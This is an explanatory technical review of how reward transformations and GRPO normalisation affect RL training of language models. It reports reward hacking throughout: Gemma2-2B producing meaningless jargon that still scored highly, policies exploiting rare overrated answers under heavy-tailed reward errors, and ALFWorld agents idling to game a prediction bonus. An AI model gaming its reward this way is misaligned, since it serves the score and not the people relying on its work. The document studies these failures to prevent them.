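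Fu and colleagues give two reasons for bounding the reward. First, high scores are the least reliable. In their runs, the reward model's estimated probability of beating the reference matched an independent judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, but matched them poorly above that. Second, very large rewards destabilise PPO's critic, the network that predicts returns. They prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)². That limit is a million at their discount factor of 0.999, so the stable critic in their plots is better evidence than the theorem that bounding the reward helps.

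The main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 prompts. With raw rewards, the score kept rising while the answers got worse. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one model trained this way produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms. The table shows how often the language model DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, preferred each trained model to the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for length. A model no better than the starting one would score 50%. The last column gives scores out of ten on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, where the starting model scored 4.56.

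| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The clipped reward probably failed because its limits move with the running mean of the model's scores, so the ceiling rises as the scores do. In a separate test with a fixed ceiling, a lower ceiling reduced reward hacking.

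Rescaling the reward by subtracting the lowest score so far and dividing by the range is a positive affine change at any given moment, so in theory it only strengthens the KL penalty. It came within four percentage points of PAR. Standardising by the mean and standard deviation is also positive affine, but it shrinks the scores less, and it failed completely. The sigmoid's slope is never above 1/4, so PAR also makes a fixed penalty count at least four times as much. Since all methods in the table used the same penalty strength, 0.005, much of PAR's advantage over raw rewards may come from its scale. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw rewards improved the answers.

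The shape of the transformation seems to matter too. During a second pass through the training data, the model with the rescaled reward got worse, while the one with PAR held steady. Sigmoid-like functions also did worse without centring. The weak result for the log-sigmoid doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' findings, because they chose a penalty to suit each reward.

A second set of experiments compared PAR only with raw rewards, on four base models and another set of conversations. Under PPO, raw rewards eventually drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero and seriously damaged Llama3.1-8B, while PAR kept Llama's win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base was stable with either reward. The differences were smaller under GRPO. Llama's win rate fell from 68% to 52% with raw rewards and ended near 62% with PAR, while Qwen finished slightly higher with raw rewards (84%) than with PAR (81%). Fu and colleagues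 attribute the smaller differences to GRPO having no critic to destabilise. But GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any gain from a smaller scale, so these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Two authors also judged 200 answers from the PAR runs by hand and found win rates of 70% and 71.5%, compared with 68.5% from the automatic judge. This supports the judge's overall figures, but they did no such check for raw rewards. According to the paper, PAR does little to improve the best model found during a run. It mainly gives developers more time to stop training before the answers deteriorate. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, did better than both rewards in several comparisons, including one on Llama where its win rate was 74%.

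### Errors with heavy tails

The formula for the best policy requires Z, the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's answers, to be finite. Z is infinite if the rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Incomes and stock returns often have heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what can happen with such rewards. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

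The reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. If X makes U heavy-tailed, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. Such a policy behaves like the starting model except that, in rare cases, it writes an answer that the reward model vastly overrates.

Suppose the probability that an answer from the starting model earns a reward above t is 1/t³. Only one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that writes such answers once in a thousand times gains at least 10 points of average reward, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02. A policy that writes answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If rewards instead followed a standard normal distribution,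 which has a light tail, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

If V itself has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting model can't have a much higher average V, so nearly all of the extra reward is error. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence at a target. This doesn't solve the problem, and Kwa and colleagues expect such runs to end with roughly the starting model's true value.

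If the error X has a light tail and is independent of V, training raises V however large the error is, because tilting by e^(U/β) is then the same as tilting V by e^(V/β) and X by e^(X/β) separately. If both are normal with the same variance, half of any gain in reward is a gain in V. If V has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises it without limit.

Independence between a reward's errors and the true value is a strong assumption. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the errors average zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre answers have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and as selection for high scores gets stricter, the average true value returns to its starting level.

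They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, although the larger reward model's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. The best one scored 2.2 against a normal average of 0.3, and the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain about 0.02 points. (A model with a limited text length has finitely many possible answers, so its scores are never heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they can behave that way over the range that matters.)

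Reward hacking still occurs with such models. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on the true value, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

A bounded reward can't have a heavy tail, so no policy can gain much reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, raising their average by d requires a KL divergence of at least 2d². The bound has to apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a sigmoid to the average reward instead makes the problem worse. Once the average is high enough, raising it further barely increases the objective, so the optimizer does best by reducing the divergence to nearly zero while keeping a few enormous reward errors.

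Even when scores are bounded, the protection depends on β. A reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the odds of one answer against another by at most e^(1/β). If the starting model writes an exploit once in a trillion answers and a typical good answer far more often, a penalty with β = 0.1 keeps the exploit rare, because e^10 is only about 22,000. At the strength of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the limit is e^200, which is so much larger than a trillion that the bound gives no protection in this case.

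Bounding the reward also does harm when its extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks, where profits have heavy tails. Clipped rewards would penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one. A developer who bounds the reward is assuming that extreme scores are mostly error, which is usually reasonable when the scores come from a model trained to judge helpfulness but seldom when they come from an account balance.

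Another approach changes the penalty instead of the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence. The best policy then multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a power of the reward instead of an exponential. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this keeps the average reward finite at any fixed distance from the starting model. Guarantees for heavy-tailed errors under the KL penalty remain an open problem, according to *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026).

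### Pairs in the wrong order

None of these curves can correct a reward model that gives the worse of two answers a higher reward, r₁, than the better one, r₂. Every strictly increasing function f keeps f(r₁) greater than f(r₂), so training multiplies the odds of the worse answer against the better one by e^((f(r₁) − f(r₂))/β), which is more than 1. Compression brings this factor closer to 1. A cap that makes the two rewards equal brings it to exactly 1, which leaves the odds as they were in the starting model. That is the best a non-decreasing function can do, and the cap discards any correct rankings among other answers with rewards above it.

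Such errors are common. The reward model in the main experiment of Fu and colleagues agreed with the human or AI labels on only about 70% of test pairs. Correcting the order of the rest requires a different reward model, and they tested three ways to get one. Averaging the weights of five reward models raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 60.7%, but the answers got worse in a second pass through the data. The other two methods, one that separates length from quality and one that restrains the reward model's own training, ended with a 0% win rate.

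## When does a correctly ordered reward give the optimizer too little to learn from?

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for this method. But they also prove that training the language model on such a reward can take arbitrarily long, because the speed of training depends on how far apart the scores are among the answers the language model actually writes.

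### Reward variance

PPO, GRPO and most other optimizers for language models are policy gradient methods, which make each sampled answer more or less likely according to its advantage. On average, the change in the model's parameters for one prompt follows the gradient

E[(r(y) − r̄) × ∇ log π(y)]

Here r̄ is the model's average reward on that prompt, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction to move the parameters to make answer y more likely. If every answer earns the same reward, r(y) − r̄ is always zero and the model learns nothing. If the rewards barely differ, the gradient is tiny and the objective is nearly flat.

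Razin and colleagues measure the differences by the reward variance:

Var = E[(r(y) − r̄)²]

The variance of the reward equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers. For three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 0.67. With rewards of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, the order is the same, but the variance is a million times smaller. Answers that the model almost never writes add little to the variance. If a model writes answers worth 0 and 0.01 about equally often, and an answer worth 2 once in a million times, the variance is only about 0.00003.

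The main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a chosen amount:

time ≥ constant × (average variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

The bound uses the reward variance under the starting model, and it holds for the true reward as well as for the one used in training. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. To prove the bound, Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, because otherwise the gradient could grow quickly once training began. They assume very small steps in proportion to the exact gradient, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples and usually rescales its steps.

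The next theorem compares two rewards in a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each answer. The first ranks all answers correctly but squeezes their rewards into a range narrower than 1/T, where T can be as large as we like. Training then takes time at least proportional to T. The second gives a reward of 1 to a single good answer and ranks almost all other pairs wrongly. With a weak enough KL penalty, training takes time at most proportional to one over that answer's starting probability.

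### Accurate rewards that train slowly

To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They relabeled preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, according to ArmoRM's scores and trained five reward models on them. The five differed in what share of their training pairs came from the language model's own answers. A sixth ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but the researchers multiplied its rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They then rescaled each reward function to the same overall spread. The table omits the two reward models trained with 75% and 25% own answers.

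| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| 0% own answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The language model was Pythia-2.8B, and the optimizer was RLOO, which subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, because the language model began to exploit their errors.

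Across six reward models, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy had a negative correlation with that gain, −0.28 when measured on the language model's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Each correlation is based on only six points, and the researchers built one of the reward models to be accurate but slow to learn from, which helps explain the negative correlations. With the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance was only 0.41.

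Rescaling the rewards to a common spread would have undone a uniform shrinking, so the researchers had to shrink them unevenly across prompts. This made the KL penalty a thousand times as large relative to the reward on the affected prompts as on the others. Even the best policy would have stayed close to the starting model on those prompts, so the slow progress reflects a stricter penalty as well as a flatter reward. Changing the penalty strength did not noticeably alter the trends, which suggests that the penalty isn't the whole explanation.

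### The same reward model with different language models

The variance of the reward depends on which answers a language model writes, so the same reward model can work for one language model and fail for another. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent answer a high score and every other answer the same low score. A language model that already writes the excellent answer fairly often will learn quickly, while one that almost never writes it will nearly always get the same low score and have little to learn from.

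Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward for three of them, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
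| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best choice for one version of Llama and the worst for the other. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three language models, and its own score rose the most. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of their answer pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the others, so little of that increase carried over to the true reward. In a repeat of the experiment with GRPO, the four reward models did about equally well on the fine-tuned Llama, but not on Pythia.

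The reward can also become flat during training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a best answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. If the starting model writes the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training first makes it write the mediocre answer almost every time. Nearly all samples then receive 0.8, the reward variance vanishes, and the model can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1 makes the ranking less accurate, but the model reaches the best answer sooner.

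### Near-ties and exact ties

A sigmoid turns Bradley-Terry scores of 4.6 and 6.9 into 0.99 and 0.999. These rewards are nearly tied, but they still distinguish the two answers. Dividing by the spread within the group gives the answers advantages of −1 and 1, as it would with the original scores. Multiplying the rewards for all prompts by a single constant is less effective, because the sigmoid shrinks gaps near its ends far more than those in the middle. Razin and colleagues add that when the variance is low, gradients estimated from samples may be mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards magnifies the noise too. In their preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards did not change the trends.

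A cap at 4 turns any two scores above 4 into 4. No later function can separate them, because its input is the same for both. Rounding can have the same effect. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sigmoids of 20 and 30 both round to 1.

Pass/fail scoring often produces exact ties. If a model attempts a maths problem eight times and passes every time, the mean reward is 1, so the numerator of every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, which leaves the GRPO formula undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case. Many programs add a small constant δ to the denominator, but 0/(0 + δ) is still zero, as *BV-Blend* (2026) points out. Eight failures also give advantages of zero.

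Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the update when k of G answers pass:

update = (√(k(G − k))/G) × (average direction of passing answers − average direction of failing ones)

The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight answers, it is 0.5 if four pass, 0.33 if one passes, and 0 if all or none pass. If each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05.

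Bay and Yearick apply the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that the language model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update, and with groups of 64, 17% still would not. They call 11.2% of the problems irreducible because the model solved them in all or none of its 64 attempts. That figure is probably too high, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

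### Resampling and choosing prompts

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards groups in which all or no answers are correct and samples new prompts until the batch is full. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 very simple prompts, this method learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The number of samples needed tends to rise as training succeeds, because more groups have all answers correct and are discarded.

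In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) try to avoid generating full groups of answers that will be useless for training. Their program first generates four to eight answers to a prompt, and generates the rest only if some of these pass and some fail. They prove that with N answers and a pass rate p under 1/4 or over 3/4, the gradient estimate's signal-to-noise ratio is below 4Np(1 − p). At p = 0.01 and N = 16 this limit is 0.63, so noise outweighs signal. They report training two to six times as fast, but since September 2025 the preprint has carried a notice that they are investigating a problem and the results may change.

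Zhang and colleagues also show that, with RLOO, this selection amounts to maximising an increasing function of each prompt's pass rate. A policy that passes every prompt is still the best, but the function weights prompts differently from a plain average, so the ranking of imperfect policies can change even though the rewards are unchanged.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling on similar grounds. When every prompt gets the same group size, the sampled answers to a hard prompt are usually all wrong and the prompt is dropped, so training concentrates on problems of middling difficulty. The paper proposes adapting the number of samples to each prompt. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling used more compute and raised the training objective but not accuracy on the task. It attributes this to the filter, which can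 remove the correct answers and keep only bad ones. DAPO's original rule keeps or drops whole groups, so the result may not apply to it.

Other remedies don't change how answers are sampled. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes GRESO, which uses past rewards to predict which prompts will produce tied answers and skips those prompts. It also describes RL-ZVP, which gives tied answers nonzero advantages based on the model's uncertainty about each word, so the distinction between those answers no longer comes from the reward.

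Designers can also break ties with partial credit, but this brings back the problem of mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model, a reward of 0.5 for each could teach it only the easy one, while a reward given only for meeting both taught it both. With some pairs of constraints, the opposite happened. A pass/fail reward works only if the starting model occasionally passes, and partial credit works only if mediocre answers aren't too much more common than good ones.

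### Which optimizers cancel a shrinking

If a designer multiplies every reward by 0.001, plain gradient steps become a thousand times smaller. Adam removes this factor because it divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by their typical recent size, and both shrink equally. GRPO removes the factor earlier, when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both methods add a small constant to the denominator, so neither removes the factor if the numbers become extremely small. RLOO only subtracts an average, so it relies on Adam to remove the factor.

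| Update rule | All rewards × 0.001 | Half the prompts × 0.001 | Exact ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | Steps 1,000 times smaller | Those prompts nearly ignored | No reward signal |
| RLOO with Adam | Cancelled | Those prompts nearly ignored | No reward signal |
| GRPO | Cancelled | Cancelled | No reward signal |

The table assumes no KL penalty. With one, Adam rescales the sum of the reward gradient and the penalty gradient. If their sizes are 1 and 0.05, dividing the rewards by 1,000 shrinks the reward gradient to 0.001 and leaves the penalty gradient at 0.05. Adam restores the size of the step, but the penalty gradient is now 50 times as large as the reward gradient, up from one twentieth of its size. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it scales up both.

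In GRPO, shrinking all rewards by the same factor usually doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty, but exact ties within a group do. *ExTra* (2026) proves that a group with identical rewards contributes only the penalty's gradient, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that the penalty dominated the updates on 190 maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. A reward transformation that gives more groups identical rewards therefore increases the penalty's influence, even if β stays the same.

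### The flat top of a bounded reward

Bounding a reward limits what a model can gain from an answer that the reward model vastly overrates, but it also shrinks the differences in reward between answers that really are excellent. Suppose a model has improved until half its answers have a 99% chance of beating the reference and the other half have a 99.9% chance. The variance of the raw scores is about 1.3. With Preference As Reward, which uses these probabilities as rewards, the variance is 0.00002, about 66,000 times smaller. Some of this reduction is intended, since Fu and colleagues found the reward model unreliable at probabilities above about 0.8. But the sigmoid shrinks the reward for real improvements in that range as well as for errors.

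Raising the reference as the model improves would restore the slope, but it would also let the ceiling rise with the scores, as it did for the clipped reward that failed in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Dividing by the group's spread also restores the signal, but it does so by magnifying the small differences the sigmoid has left, including those that come from errors. A fixed cap is safer in this respect, because GRPO can't separate answers that all score exactly the maximum, whether the differences between them are real or errors.

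## What does dividing rewards by their spread within a group do?

Converting scores from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because GRPO subtracts each group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The same holds if a designer picks a different conversion for every prompt, multiplying that prompt's rewards by a positive number a and adding a constant b:

((a × rᵢ + b) − (a × mean + b)) / (a × standard deviation) = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

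Adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards doesn't change which policy maximises expected return, but multiplying them by a different positive factor for each prompt can. Neither changes what GRPO learns, because it subtracts each group's mean reward and divides by the group's spread. This puts each prompt's rewards on their own interval scale and discards information about how large reward differences on one prompt are compared with those on another.

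Suppose half the answers to a trivia question contain a typo and score 0, while the rest score 0.1. For a medical question, half the answers are dangerous and score 0, while the rest score 10. The advantages are −1 and 1 in both groups. Raising the medical question's rewards therefore won't make it count for more, but a designer can sample it more often or multiply its advantages after the division.

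### The objective for pass/fail rewards

The division also changes what the optimizer maximises across prompts. The effect is easiest to work out when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular training methods each raise the average, over prompts, of some increasing function of p, and that the weights a method puts on sampled answers determine the function.

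REINFORCE, the original policy gradient method, moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y) for each correct answer y that it samples. Since π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y), the average move is the sum of ∇π(y) over all correct answers, which is ∇p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. REINFORCE therefore maximises the average of p itself. Subtracting a mean reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

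Rejection sampling keeps only the correct answers and averages the same directions over them. Because correct answers are a fraction p of all answers, the average is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. (This is exact if the program samples until it has a fixed number of correct answers, and approximate if it samples a fixed number in total.)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which for pass/fail rewards is √(p(1 − p)). With groups large enough to estimate it well, the average move is

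∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

so GRPO maximises the average of arcsin √p, up to a constant factor. The table shows the weight that each method gives to a small improvement in p. The last column follows from the exact formula that Bay and Yearick give for finite groups.

| Pass rate p | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 2.6 |
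| 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 2.6 |

In theory, GRPO gives a weight of 10 to a prompt with a 1% or 99% pass rate, but reaching that weight would take a few hundred answers per prompt. With groups of eight, these prompts count only about 1.4 times as much as a prompt with an even split of passes and failures. With groups of two or three, the standard deviation is the same in every group that contains both a pass and a failure, so dividing by it only increases the step size.

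A high weight also doesn't mean a large update, because ∇p is small near the extremes. In the simplest model, where one adjustable number controls p, the gradient is p(1 − p), and dividing by the standard deviation leaves √(p(1 − p)). Both are largest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, the update is 4% of its maximum without the division and 20% with it. Using Llama-3.1-8B's published pass rates on Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimate that problems the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 13.9% of the total update size without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% without it and 17.0% with it.

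Davis and Recht caution that the choice of function may not matter much. With only one prompt, every increasing function of p ranks all policies the same way. If a model is expressive enough to answer every prompt correctly, all three objectives are highest when it does. The choice matters when getting better at one prompt makes the model worse at another. Suppose a model must settle for one of two policies on a pair of prompts.

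| Policy | Pass rates | Average p | Average log p | Average arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 70% and 70% | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.99 |
| Uneven | 100% and 38% | 0.69 | −0.48 | 1.12 |

REINFORCE and rejection sampling favour the even policy, while GRPO favours the uneven one, even though the uneven policy solves slightly less. The arcsine curve gets steeper again above p = 0.5, so a gain on a nearly solved prompt can outweigh a larger drop in solve rate on a harder one. GRPO's division helps easy prompts just as much as hard ones, though people often describe it as extra help for hard prompts.

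Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function to p itself. They also show how to choose weights for almost any other function. For example, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives roughly the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

### Graded rewards and groups of two

When rewards can take more than two values, the division also affects comparisons within a prompt. The extreme case is a group of two answers. The mean is halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the better answer gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether they scored 10 and 9 or 10 and 1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that training then depends only on how often each answer beats another that the model might write, so only the order of the rewards matters. With groups of two, scores of 1, 2 and 10 for answers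 A, B and C lead to the same training as scores of 1, 9 and 10, although in a group of three this change reverses the sign of B's advantage.

Vojnovic and Yun also work out which mix of answers GRPO settles on when there is a KL penalty. Suppose the model can write only two answers to a prompt, and the better one, a, starts with probability π₀(a). With GRPO's usual form of the penalty and groups of two, the final probability of a is

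π(a) = ½ × (1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βπ₀(a)))

which is never below 1 − β. At β = 0.04, the default in a widely used training library at the time, the model ends up writing the better answer at least 96% of the time, even if it started at 1%. With very large groups the minimum is 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8%. The size of the gap between the two rewards doesn't appear in either formula. If a developer instead subtracts an ordinary KL penalty from the raw reward, a gap of 0.001 multiplies the odds by only e^0.025, and an answer that started at 1% stays at about 1%.

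With large groups, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation σ has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and multiplying the penalty strength β by σ. As the model concentrates on one answer, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens, which lets the model concentrate further.

The reliability of the reward still matters. If noise makes a beat the other answer 60% of the time and lose 40% of the time, the formula for groups of two holds with β divided by 0.2, the difference between those two rates. The guaranteed minimum then drops from 96% to 80%.

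Losing the size of a reward can do the most damage when the reward is noisy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model sometimes forecasts 70% and sometimes 100%. The reward is minus the squared error, known as the Brier score. If the event happens, the two forecasts earn −0.09 and 0. If it doesn't, they earn −0.49 and −1. The honest 70% forecast earns −0.21 on average and the overconfident one −0.30, so the score favors honesty. But every answer in a group is scored against the same outcome, and for a given mix of the two forecasts, the division makes the overconfident forecast's 0.09 lead when the event happens as large as its 0.51 deficit when it doesn't. The overconfident forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so GRPO trains the model towards it.

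*AlphaBet* (2026) found this kind of distortion when it used GRPO to train GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, to forecast events with and without dividing rewards by their spread. The runs with the division produced increasingly overconfident probabilities, whether the reward was the Brier score or a logarithmic score, and both scores got worse. The outcome the model considered most likely occurred about as often either way, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

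### Bias or adaptive step size

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, were the first to argue for dropping the division. They say it creates a question-level difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the mean. It also drops a second division, by answer length, which penalizes long wrong answers less per word than short ones. Neither division appears when they derive the gradient of the expected reward.

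The Dr. GRPO experiments give little evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread, because they removed both that division and the length term. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers than one trained with GRPO and reasoned about as well, but one would expect shorter answers from removing the length term. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also removed both, in short runs with a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. Two runs scored 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The improvement is about as large as the difference between the two runs.

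Differences in step size complicate comparisons between training with and without the division. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that if one answer in a group of eight is correct, dropping the division makes the advantages just over a third as large. Adam cancels a scale factor shared by all prompts, but plain gradient steps don't. Bay and Yearick's simulation used plain steps, and the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Some of that lead probably comes from larger steps. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so learning one couldn't interfere with learning another, and both versions would have solved them all eventually.

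Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the main defence of the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. An optimizer can safely take only shorter steps where the objective curves more sharply, because the slope changes sooner. Ge and colleagues prove that in a simple model, the curvature of a prompt's pass rate is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. The optimizer can therefore take larger steps on prompts with a small spread, and the division makes those steps larger. They also prove a better convergence guarantee for GRPO than for REINFORCE if the standard deviation of the rewards, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4.

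The proof assumes that an update for one prompt doesn't affect the others. This means that prompts don't compete, and Davis and Recht say that in this case the choice of objective doesn't change the optimum. Both sides could therefore be right, because the division can speed up progress on prompts that don't interfere with each other and also bias the compromise between prompts that do. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly independent at the start of training but became less so as it went on.

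These experiments are better controlled than the earlier ones, since all versions subtracted the same mean and used the same Adam-type optimizer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, the versions did equally well for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the version that divided by the spread led REINFORCE by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the lead later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the difference was within the variation between runs.

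Ge and colleagues also tested a variant that picks prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards and then divides the rewards by it. The two factors cancel on average, so the variant follows the gradient of the plain average pass rate. It performed slightly better than all the others on the 7-billion-parameter model. This suggests that at least some of the benefit comes from spending less time on prompts the model can no longer learn from, which doesn't require changing the objective.

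Another option is to divide by the spread across a whole batch of prompts, which preserves relative sizes within the batch. But *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that once a model has solved nearly all its training problems, the spread across the batch becomes small and dividing by it turns noise into large updates. Removing this division from PPO left the training reward about the same and improved results on unseen problems from a maths competition.

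### A small bonus in groups of failures

When every answer in a group fails, the rewards are normally tied and the group contributes no reward signal. If a small additional reward breaks the tie, dividing by the spread enlarges the resulting differences to the same scale as in any other group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how harmful this can be.

Wang trained language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing the task within 50 steps and 0 otherwise. To give it feedback along the way, Wang had it predict what it would observe next, and at each step added a bonus of λ times the change in the accuracy of its predictions. The bonuses in an episode add up to λ times the overall change in accuracy, so with λ = 0.1 they could change the return by at most 0.1. Ng and colleagues' guarantee for potential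 shaping doesn't apply to these bonuses, because the potential depends on the agent's predictions and not only on the state.

In a group where every attempt fails, the task reward is the same for all. If sᵢ is the prediction bonus before multiplication by λ, and other differences are negligible, the advantage is

λ(sᵢ − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

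and λ has disappeared. Wang tried values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three cases, compared with about 0.1 without the division. (They could get so large because the software pooled the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 values, before normalising.) All three agents ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. They had learned to stay where nothing surprising happens, and they predicted their observations perfectly until time ran out. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

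The table gives success rates over 140 test games for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 44% (average of three runs) |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7% |
| The same, without groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |
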